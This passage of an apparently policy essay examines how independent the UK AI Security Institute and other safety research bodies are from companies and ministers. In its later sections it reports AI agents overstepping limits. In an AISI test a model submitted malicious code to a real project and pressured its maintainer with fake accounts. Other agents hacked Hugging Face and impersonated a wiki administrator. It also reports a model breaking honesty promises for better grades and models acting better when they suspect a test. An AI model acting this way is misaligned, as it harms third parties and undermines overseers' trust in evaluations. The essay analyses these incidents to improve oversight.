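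The hardest question is whether working for a company changes what people study. Companies may steer their staff towards certain topics, but they also hire people who already work on those topics. Academics who want to study large models also have good reason to look for a company partner, so Houssard's mixed teams could resemble company teams because of the company's influence or because of the academics' existing interests. A better test would follow researchers before and after they changed employer and compare them with similar people who stayed. Jurowetzki and colleagues did something close to this for novelty and influence, but none of the studies here has done it for safety topics.

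### The case for dividing the work

Strauss and colleagues' own figures are the best evidence against the claim that companies simply avoid safety research. About 16% of the companies' generative AI papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities', and the companies' safety papers were the most cited. Companies do this research partly because it can improve their products. Alignment researchers trained models to follow instructions, for example, which helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products successful.

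Companies can also study things that outsiders can't, because they have every saved copy of a model, its training data and records of how millions of people use it. Besiroglu and colleagues worried about scrutiny, but they expected company and academic research to complement each other, with companies examining how whole systems behave in use and academics providing criticism from outside. On this view, public researchers waste money if they repeat what companies already do well.

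This arrangement is weak because nobody assigns the work. Companies have good reason to study failures that annoy customers, which may be why they publish so much on accuracy. They have less incentive to study a danger when users can't recognise it, when the harm falls on other people or when a rival is about to release a competing model. Public funders would have to look for the questions that companies have left unstudied and pay for research on them. Besiroglu and colleagues proposed reserving some public computing for such work, including safety and the close examination of large models, but safety is not among the listed priorities for the UK's largest computing awards.

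Maganur and Kejriwal found that companies and universities also write far fewer papers together than they would if authors chose partners at random. This was true in every major area of AI they examined. The comparison is rough, because many papers gave no clear affiliation and people usually work with colleagues anyway. But if few researchers work with the other side, each side learns about the other's results mainly through publications.

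Chesterman and Loy want universities to act as a counterweight to companies. They suggest that universities audit the models scientists use, keep records of where data came from and reward staff for repeating other people's studies. Companies have little reason to pay for such work. It would help most with checking published claims and less with research on deployment, where outsiders mainly lack records of what happens when people use the products. A larger public supercomputer would not provide those records.

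Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders different levels of access to those records. Approved academics would get limited samples with personal details protected, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would receive some legal protection, since the records could otherwise be used against them in court. The researchers compare this to rules that require banks to report suspicious transactions but protect them from lawsuits over those reports.

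Public bodies could begin some of this research without waiting for such a system. Hospitals, schools and government offices use AI products, so they can record how often a chatbot misleads a doctor or how a pupil's work changes after months of using one. They would need consent from the people involved and researchers with enough time, but they would not need a company's permission to observe their own staff. Medicine is also one of the areas where companies publish least relative to universities.

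## What independence means and how public bodies can lack it

A hospital can record how often a chatbot misleads its doctors without asking the company that made it. But the hospital may have its own reasons to go easy on the chatbot. Perhaps the company supplied it free, or the managers who chose it don't want to learn that they chose badly. Being public is therefore not the same as being independent, and independence itself has at least five senses:

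- Funding: nobody with a stake in the result pays for the work.
- Access: researchers can get models and data without the consent of the company they are studying.
- Agenda: nobody with a stake in the answer chooses the question.
- Publication: nobody with a stake in the result can block, alter or delay it.
- Personnel: the researchers have no recent job, likely future job or other personal tie with the organisation they are judging.

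Few bodies have all five. METR refuses money from AI companies but relies on them for tokens and unreleased models, so it is much more independent in funding than in access. Its embedded assessors have excellent access, but the companies can redact the assessors' reports.

Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute (AISI), and it can publish quickly. It released findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But AISI could test Mythos only because Anthropic agreed. AISI also tells recruits that its senior staff include people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models it tests.

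University researchers can lack independence in ways that readers can't see. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looked for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or written papers with their staff. About 49% of the articles had such an author, but readers could find a company tie in only 20%. The test is broad, since one past paper with a Google employee was enough, but it used the journals' own time limits for declaring interests. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie within those limits.

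Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. The companies may have steered researchers towards users' behaviour and away from their products, or misinformation researchers may have needed more help from the companies.

### Why a company's findings need an outside check

A company can start selling a model it finds safe, but if it finds the model dangerous, it may have to delay the release, pay for repairs or face new rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a powerful industry facing regulation has an interest in acting "to pollute the evidence base". On this view, nobody should rely on a company's safety findings until someone without that interest has checked them.

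Evidence can become biased without anyone lying. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies can keep unwelcome results private, publish the welcome ones and design studies that are likely to reassure. They can also fund academics who already hold convenient views, without interfering in their work. Those academics may be completely honest, but they will publish more and rise faster than academics without company money.

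Meta's research on Facebook shows how much a study's design can affect its findings. In a study of the platform's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.1. In studies of the 2020 US election, Meta and its academic partners corrected for the number of comparisons they made, which makes it harder to declare an effect. One estimate was a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump among people who left the platform. The correction raised its p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the researchers did not count it as significant, though it would still have passed the well-being study's threshold. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, but a company that does so only when looking for harm makes harms harder to detect than benefits.

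An AI company has similar choices. It could honestly report how well its model hacks with a small token budget, and readers would be much more reassured than if it had tested with a larger one.

### What companies have disclosed

AI companies have been more open than this argument would predict. In September 2026, Narayan told Parliament about several cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of these cases themselves. OpenAI staff also helped write the reward-seeking study, in which a late copy of o3 often broke a promise to be honest if that would earn it a better grade. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release, which presumably cost it sales.

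Companies sometimes disclose faults, but outsiders can't tell what share they disclose because they don't know how many the companies found. Some disclosures were also hard to avoid. For example, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face might have traced the attack on its own.

Past scandals suggest that companies are most tempted to keep quiet about a problem when fixing it would make their business unprofitable. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice that their product damaged lungs, and Exxon predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s. According to Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, neither industry disclosed its findings. The o3 study is the closest of these AI disclosures to such a case, because it raised doubts about a training method that the whole industry uses. OpenAI published it anyway, but didn't have to withdraw a product as a result.

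Outside checkers can have a stake in the result too. A safety institute may find it easier to get money when ministers are worried. In October 2026 the government gave AISI an extra £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI's warnings may still be right, but others should be able to check its methods, just as they should a company's.

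### What sponsored research looks like in other fields

Medicine has the best evidence on whether sponsors influence results, because thousands of drug trials address similar questions and most trial reports list their funders. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) is a systematic review, meaning that it gathered every study that met criteria set in advance. It combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

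The table gives risk ratios, which show how much more often something happened in the sponsored studies. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
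| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 in 100 sponsored studies did. This is a substantial difference, but it doesn't make sponsored research worthless. The comparison of harms is the most relevant to AI safety but the least certain. It rests on only four papers, and its confidence interval includes no effect and large effects in either direction.

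The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of method, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the bias comes from something these checks don't measure. If the same is true of AI, an expert may find the tests in a company's safety report well run and still miss bias in which tests the company chose or which results it left out.

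Companies may also pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. That explanation is weaker for the last row of the table, where sponsored studies more often reached conclusions their own results didn't support.

Newer figures show the same pattern. Among heavily cited trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials (92%) with only company funding and 85 of 106 (80%) with mixed funding. The gap may be much larger in nutrition. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of language technology, cites a nutrition review in which fully company-funded studies were seven times as likely as those with no company funding to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

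Animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, are an exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that studies without company money found larger benefits than sponsored ones. One plausible reason is that companies need to know whether a drug works before they pay for expensive human trials. Even so, 18 of 19 sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others, although that difference could be due to chance.

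AI companies probably face the same mix of incentives. While developing a model, they want accurate tests because undetected faults are expensive. When they publish, they also want to reassure customers and regulators. Outside checks may therefore be most useful when they compare what a company knows with what it publishes, rather than repeat its tests.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as "an independent, non-profit organisation". The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical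 support.

The lab is more independent in funding than its headline total of £300 million suggests, because all the cash announced so far is public. Companies are providing up to two thirds of the total, but Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that they are giving credits and access, not cash. The lab can't use OpenAI's credits to pay a biologist or buy a rival's model. The credits also probably cost the companies less than their face value, since companies normally charge customers more than it costs to run a model.

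The lab has much less independence of access. If OpenAI or Anthropic withdrew, it would lose its best tools. It could continue with its public money, open-weight models and other partners, though probably more slowly. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models, and the British company Basecamp Research will provide biology models.

The government set the lab's mission, which gives the lab some independence of agenda. The credits could still influence which projects it chooses, because work that a language model can do will seem almost free, while collecting hospital samples will use up scarce cash. There may be good scientific reasons to choose the language-model projects, but the lab should compare them with other projects as if it were paying full price for the tokens.

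In its announcement, the government promised a scientific advisory committee with members from academia, industry and charities, but it did not name them, set out rules on conflicts of interest or cover publication rights. These gaps matter less than they would at AISI, because the lab's first task is to defend against disease rather than judge its sponsors' models. But its remit also includes biological risks that AI makes worse. Its scientists might find that a sponsor's model gives dangerous help to someone making a pathogen, so they would need to know in advance whom they could tell and whether the sponsor could stop them.

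### AISI's agreement with Google DeepMind

AISI tests DeepMind's models and also does research with the company. In December 2025 it announced an agreement to share data and ideas, publish jointly and collaborate on research. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists two initial topics: how to monitor models' written reasoning and how AI affects the economy. DeepMind's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, adds a third, how AI affects people's emotions and relationships. In it, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that a model can harm someone's well-being even while following instructions correctly.

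The research agreement is part of a wider one between the government and Google. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) lasts 36 months, isn't legally binding and commits neither side to spend money. DeepMind will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". In the same document, the company agrees to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments and to seek to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

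AISI's funding remains independent, because it receives no money from DeepMind under the agreement. Its access is better than before, but DeepMind can still end it. The agenda is shared, and DeepMind publicly supports all three topics. The topics are also good ones, because companies publish little about people's relationships with chatbots, and AISI could hardly study a model's full reasoning without its developer's help. The risk is that AISI's staff work on questions that suit both sides and have less time for the ones DeepMind would not have chosen.

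Co-authors normally all have to approve a joint paper, so either AISI or DeepMind can in practice block one. That does less damage if AISI can still publish its own tests of DeepMind's models. The two organisations' announcements did not explain what happens when they disagree. Working together for three years also makes disagreement harder, because researchers may become friends and some will hope to work for the other side one day.

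The wider agreement addresses conflicts of interest only in future procurement. Taking part is supposed to give Google no advantage when it bids for government contracts. The agreement includes no similar promise about testing. Fortune (2025) reported that the government was already using Gemini in schools and to digitise planning documents when it signed. If AISI found a serious fault in Gemini, the finding would therefore embarrass the government as well as Google.

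### Independence from government

AISI's position inside a government department creates this second conflict of interest. Ministers want to know about dangerous models, but they also want AI companies to invest in Britain and sell useful tools to public services. The government announced a deal with Anthropic when it renamed AISI in February 2025 (Meyer, 2025). The October 2026 package included £120 million for AISI and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund to invest in British AI companies.

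Ministers can influence research without suppressing results, because they can choose AISI's leaders, set its budget and decide some of its topics. In a letter to Parliament, Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from every source, open or closed. That was a reasonable instruction, but a minister could use the same power to steer AISI away from examining an important investor.

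Staff can also have two government roles. Jade Leung became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This should help AISI's findings reach people who can act on them. But one person may then help shape a policy and help lead the institute whose evidence could show that the policy is wrong.

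AISI has published unwelcome findings. It was among the bodies that reported agent incidents over the summer. In a November letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. But AISI published the letter because Burnham asked it to, according to the Prime Minister's Office, and the letter supported his call for an international agreement. A better test of AISI's independence would be a report that ministers didn't want published.

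Some proposals would give AISI more interests to balance. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want AISI to support British assurance firms, which test AI systems for paying clients. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI would help set the standards for government contracts, and a separate body would certify the firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that no other public body is better placed for AISI's role, and they may be right. But after years of helping these firms grow, AISI would find it harder to announce that their tests didn't work.

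### Whether the change of name changed the research

When the government founded AISI in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised that it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. After AISI was renamed, Kyle wrote that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department would cover. He also created a team to work with the Home Office on research into criminal misuse.

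Critics thought the government was abandoning ordinary people's concerns. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, warned that a range of harms might go unaddressed. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that using frontier models in defence could itself threaten national security.

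Kyle insisted that AISI's work "won't change". Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's letter also kept one major safety topic that has little to do with criminals or hostile states, the possibility of dangers "from the models themselves".

AISI's later work mostly supports the claim of continuity. It still studies alignment and how models persuade people, and its November 2026 letter was about loss of human control. Its new research with DeepMind also covers jobs and, according to DeepMind, emotional well-being, which are not usually considered security topics. The clear exception is bias, which AISI dropped. Silva found that safety researchers elsewhere rarely study bias either, so they were unlikely to pick it up. A count of AISI's projects and staff by topic before and after February 2025 would be better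 evidence of how much its work changed than its name is.

The episode shows that AISI lacks independence of agenda. A minister took a subject out of its remit, and no law required him to consult Parliament or AISI's scientists first.

### Remedies and their costs

Parliament could give AISI statutory status, with its own board, a protected budget and a legal duty to publish. Ministers would then find it harder to change its agenda or hold back its reports. But statutory status wouldn't automatically give AISI access to companies' models, so it could still depend on the companies for that access.

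A law would also take parliamentary time, and an AISI more distant from government might lose some influence. Burnham acted on AISI's letter within days, which he might not have done for an outside body. Companies might also share less with AISI voluntarily if they began to see it as a regulator.

Pooled levies are a way to make funding more independent. Each company would pay into a common fund by a fixed formula, and people with no ties to the companies would decide how to spend it. AISI's Alignment Project already has a voluntary version, backed by OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services alongside charities and public bodies, according to the UK government. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from withdrawing their support if they dislike the results, as voluntary backers can. Company pledges to the EU's RAISE programme could have the same weakness as other voluntary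 funding.

A levy to fund the research body needn't be large for frontier companies. If five companies shared £100 million a year equally, each would pay £20 million. The government would need a law to collect it, and companies could pass the cost on to customers. If the levy were based on sales, the research body would also have a financial interest in the industry's growth. Researchers would use the money to buy tokens, so much of it could go back to the companies.

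Publication rights are the easiest remedy, because a contract can set them without a new law. The two sides could agree before a study that the researchers will publish whatever they find. The company might get 30 days to identify trade secrets or dangerous details, and an independent person could settle disputes. Negotiating this takes lawyers and time, and some companies would refuse or offer less access. Readers would still have to judge the study itself, because openness makes bias easier to find but doesn't necessarily prevent it. In the recent clinical trials, results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials whose full protocol was available and in 84% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

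Limits on moving between AISI and companies would harm AISI most by making recruitment harder. A rule could require staff to wait six months before joining a company whose models they had tested. Paying someone on AISI's top advertised salary of £145,000 during the wait would cost £72,500, or about £1.1 million for 15 such people, which AISI could afford. The bigger problem would be researchers turning down a two-year post because the wait would delay their next job. A similar ban on recent company staff joining AISI would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models.

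Recusal is a milder rule, under which someone who recently left DeepMind could work at AISI but not lead its tests of Gemini. A small team might then run short of experts, especially if several had come from the same company. Declaring ties is easier still. Because some of its authors had worked on models or tests that it analysed, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) disclosed these ties and applied the same procedure to every source. But voluntary declarations often fail, as the social media study found. Someone other than the researchers would have to check them, and AISI would have to pay for that as well.

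## The UK's AI Security Institute and the research it funds

Ministers can redirect AISI and companies can refuse to work with it, partly because it is a state research institute, which employs scientists to study questions the government needs answered. A regulator enforces rules, and a grant council pays researchers who work elsewhere. For example, the UK's medicines regulator can take a dangerous drug off the market, and a research council can pay for a study of what went wrong. When an AI model proves dangerous, AISI can warn the company and ministers and publish its findings, but it can't stop anyone selling the model.

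*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper DSIT published in November 2023, said that AISI should "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI and would not be a regulator. In April 2026, Narayan was asked about requiring independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. He wrote that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and that AISI's job was to build an evidence base.

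Under this approach, health regulators handle AI in hospitals and financial regulators handle it in banks. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that no single body coordinates these regulators, which leaves gaps. AISI may therefore discover a danger that is the responsibility of several regulators or of none.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

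AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce was originally meant to help Britain build and use large AI models as well as make them safe, but the emphasis soon moved to safety under its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. When a House of Lords committee asked the minister Viscount Camrose about the change later that year, he suggested that choosing between safety and innovation was "a false dichotomy", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

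The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In his statement on the second change, Kyle named a "fairness innovation challenge" among the programmes that would deal with bias instead of AISI (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until 22 July 2026. That day the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI's website still listed DSIT as its parent department at the end of November.

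The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, who can act on its warnings. But the Cabinet Office, which now employs AISI's testers, also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service and is trying to persuade officials to use the products AISI tests.

AISI has no legal identity of its own. No act of Parliament created it, so a prime minister could close it as easily as Burnham moved it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* cites press reports that DSIT was drafting a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. The government never brought the bill to Parliament.

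The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The budget is nearly three times the commitments that the nonprofit FAR.AI announced for 2025. Technical salaries probably take up a small part of it. Even if 100 people all earned the top advertised salary of £145,000, they would cost £14.5 million before pensions, less than a quarter of the budget. The rest has to pay for other staff, tests, computing and grants.

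In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI's testing and research and for developing technical standards. HM Treasury did not say what period the money covers. It is probably a total for several years, because the same announcement described other money as £10 million "per year". The £120 million would raise AISI's annual budget by 45%, to £96 million, if spread over four years, and would nearly double the budget if spread over two.

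The institute received the money while its leadership was changing. According to the Cabinet Office, Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September. By then, the interim director had left and Irving had said he would leave. Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, now run the institute.

### Why the government did not use the Alan Turing Institute

Britain already had a national institute for AI, the Alan Turing Institute, when Sunak set up the taskforce. Five universities and a research council founded it in 2015. It is a charity with its own trustees, and its researchers work on subjects from health and weather forecasting to defence. The research council gave it £100 million for the five years from 2024. That is £20 million a year, less than a third of AISI's budget, though the Turing also has other income.

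The government set up a new team instead of giving the Alan Turing Institute more money and a safety mission because it wanted a team that could start within weeks and recruit from the companies. Using the Turing, a charity, would have avoided the cost of starting again and made the work more independent of ministers. But the government also wanted access to unreleased models, and a prime minister can probably get companies to promise that more easily than a charity can. In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed to give the UK early or priority access for safety research.

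Secrecy may have been another reason, since some of AISI's work concerns weapons and involves the intelligence agencies. This reason is weaker, because the Turing also does defence research.

The Turing's later history suggests that legal separation alone would not make AISI independent. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the Turing asking it to focus on defence and national security, and warned that the government could review its long-term funding. Its chief executive announced her departure that September. The Turing had its own trustees and legal identity, but it depended heavily on government money. An arm's-length AISI with a single government funder would be in much the same position.

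The Alan Turing Institute can pursue questions for their scientific interest, while AISI has to tell ministers what the newest models can do. The two can still work together, as they did with Anthropic on the study of malicious documents in training data.

### How AISI tests a model

AISI's work on hacking shows what an evaluation involves. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), its researchers built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, including finding a way in, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. They also built a simulated industrial control system where the attack had seven steps. They tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, and counted how many steps each completed.

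Counting steps is important because no model finished, so a pass-or-fail test would have given them all zero. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average on the company network rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single attempt, with more tokens, reached step 22. The industrial system was much harder, and the newest models averaged fewer than two of its seven steps.

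A few months later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished a whole range in six of ten attempts. Officials would have had some warning if they had followed the step counts, but not if they had seen only the earlier failures.

The ranges are easier than many real networks because nobody is defending them. A real security team might notice the attack early and disconnect the machine. A model that finishes a range can therefore probably take over the network of a small, poorly defended company, but finishing a range is much weaker evidence that it could take over a bank's.

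AISI also tests safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets round a model's safety rules on almost any request. The time its staff needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, which summarised AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report. They still got round the safeguards of every system they tested. Needing several hours is an obstacle for a casual user, but not for a terrorist group with a few patient members.

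The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says such findings are mainly used to inform policy and guide work with developers. The work with developers produces quicker results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. A company can then fix a fault before customers see it, though outsiders usually can't check how well it did so.

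### The persuasion study

AISI's best-known academic result depended much less on the companies. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues from AISI and several universities studied what makes a chatbot good at changing people's political views. AISI lists the paper among its featured work.

Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in three experiments. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes with those in a control group. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

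Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to each person's age, politics or personality, which many people had feared, added less than one point to its persuasive effect on average. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. Combining the most effective methods moved participants by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26.

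The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, roughly 30% of the models' claims were wrong. A campaign that wanted only to win votes would therefore have a reason to use a chatbot that misinforms people, even if nobody had told the chatbot to lie.

The experiments probably overstate the effect chatbots would have in an election, because the participants had agreed to discuss politics with one and most voters could end the conversation. But more than a third of the effect remained a month later, so the participants had not simply been humouring the researchers.

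The study is encouraging for public research because the team needed no unreleased model and no company's approval. It could train open-weight models to persuade and use closed ones as customers do. The study also filled a gap, since Strauss and colleagues found only six company papers on persuasion, flattery and addiction in just over five years. The main obstacle for a university would have been recruiting 77,000 people.

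### Inspect

AISI gives away much of the software it uses for testing. The main program, Inspect, has been free for anyone to use and alter since May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts:

- a dataset, which contains the tasks and usually the correct answers
- a solver, which sets out how the model attempts each task and what tools it can use
- a scorer, which marks the result

Someone who has built a test can run it on another model by changing little more than the model's name. They can also limit how many tokens the model uses.

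Several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. METR is one of them. Shared software saves each group from writing its own and makes it easier to repeat someone else's test. Inspect also remains useful when an institute loses early access to models. When AISI temporarily lost such access to American models in September 2026, it could have kept improving Inspect and using it on open-weight models.

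A mistake in a shared tool could affect results in several countries at once, and those results would then seem to confirm each other. Anyone can inspect the code, which makes mistakes easier to find. Evaluators could also repeat their most important tests with different software.

Inspect can run a model's commands in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. But the people who set up a test decide what the sandbox connects to, and in July 2026 AISI left one connected to the internet.

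### The test that reached a real software project

The model in that test was Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and concluded that it caused no harm.

*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) lists this as one of three major incidents in which AI agents evaded containment and took unauthorised actions. AISI's testers had given the model internet access, so it did not need to break out to reach the project. AISI had published an account by early September. In another incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and impersonated an administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public.

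AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful, so it could apparently recognise the harm and go ahead anyway. Anthropic's own October assessment called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes the situation is real.

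The replay suggests that public testers need barriers that work whatever the model does, because telling a model that a target is real may not restrain it. AISI could block internet access by default and allow only a short list of sites. It could also require a person to approve anything the model tries to send to an outside system, such as code or a new account registration. Staff could watch tests and stop them, though this becomes difficult with hundreds of attempts at once.

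These barriers can make tests less realistic. Real hackers download tools and look things up, so a model without internet access may seem less capable than it is. Testers can build copies of websites, but a capable model may detect that they are fake and behave better than it otherwise would. AISI therefore had a sensible reason to allow internet access, but not to let a model with its safeguards off contact strangers.

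Nobody outside AISI clearly had the job of investigating. AISI and Anthropic each wrote an account, and each had a stake in how readers divided the blame between the test and the model. Britain handles air accidents better, because a separate branch of government investigates them and neither the airline nor the aviation regulator has to judge itself.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed "enforceable containment" and compulsory incident reporting among the gaps in British law. The committee was thinking mainly of companies, but Parliament could apply the same rules to public testers. AISI could more easily ask companies for strict containment if it were legally required to meet the same standard.

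### Money for outside researchers

AISI also funds outside research. In 2025 it launched a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund could support 25 projects if each received the maximum grant. Its topics included preventing misuse, protecting critical systems and keeping AI agents under human oversight. A £200,000 grant might employ one researcher for two years, which is enough for work on open-weight models but not for training large ones.

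The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million by February 2026, when the government announced that OpenAI was adding £5.6 million. Besides OpenAI and other companies, the backers include the charity Schmidt Sciences, Canada's AI safety institute and UKRI. The first round funded 60 projects in eight countries. They would have received an average of £450,000 each if the whole £27 million had gone to them, but the government also planned a second round.

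OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the total. It seems fair that the companies are paying for research into how to control their own products, and AISI runs the fund. Still, applicants who want to show that OpenAI's whole approach to alignment is mistaken might wonder how welcome their proposals would be. AISI could reassure them by publishing how it chooses projects and confirming that company backers have no vote.

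The largest of the three programmes is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious, high-risk research. ARIA set aside £59 million for the programme, which aims to give mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, whereas most testing can show only that a model behaved well in the cases tried.

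In the programme's original design, researchers build a mathematical model of the system the AI will control, for example an electricity grid. They then write down precisely what must never happen, such as demand exceeding supply for more than a certain time. The AI proposes a way to run the grid, together with a proof that it meets the rule. A separate, much simpler program checks the proof and rejects the proposal if the proof fails, so nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it works inside.

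The guarantee is only as good as the mathematical model and the rule. Engineers can describe a grid quite well, but nobody can write equations for all the ways a chatbot might affect a lonely teenager. Safeguarded AI is therefore most promising for machinery and software, and much less promising against persuasion or bad medical advice. A company under commercial pressure would probably not start such a long, uncertain project, which is a good reason to fund it publicly.

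ARIA has a problem with independence too. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, who had taken what she described as a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his position at ARIA. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, she called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how ARIA's commercially valuable information about other organisations was protected. Clifford would not normally pick projects, because ARIA's programme directors design its programmes. But a chair oversees those directors, and standing aside from individual decisions would be difficult because so much of ARIA's research involves AI.

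Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against "becoming a research funder", because its technical staff are scarce and should do work that nobody else can. This is a good reason to let UKRI handle applications and payments, but a weaker reason to stop AISI from choosing the topics, because its researchers know which problems the companies have left unsolved.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI sent Burnham a four-page letter from de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), which the government published the next day under the institute's name (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to a committee of senior MPs, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

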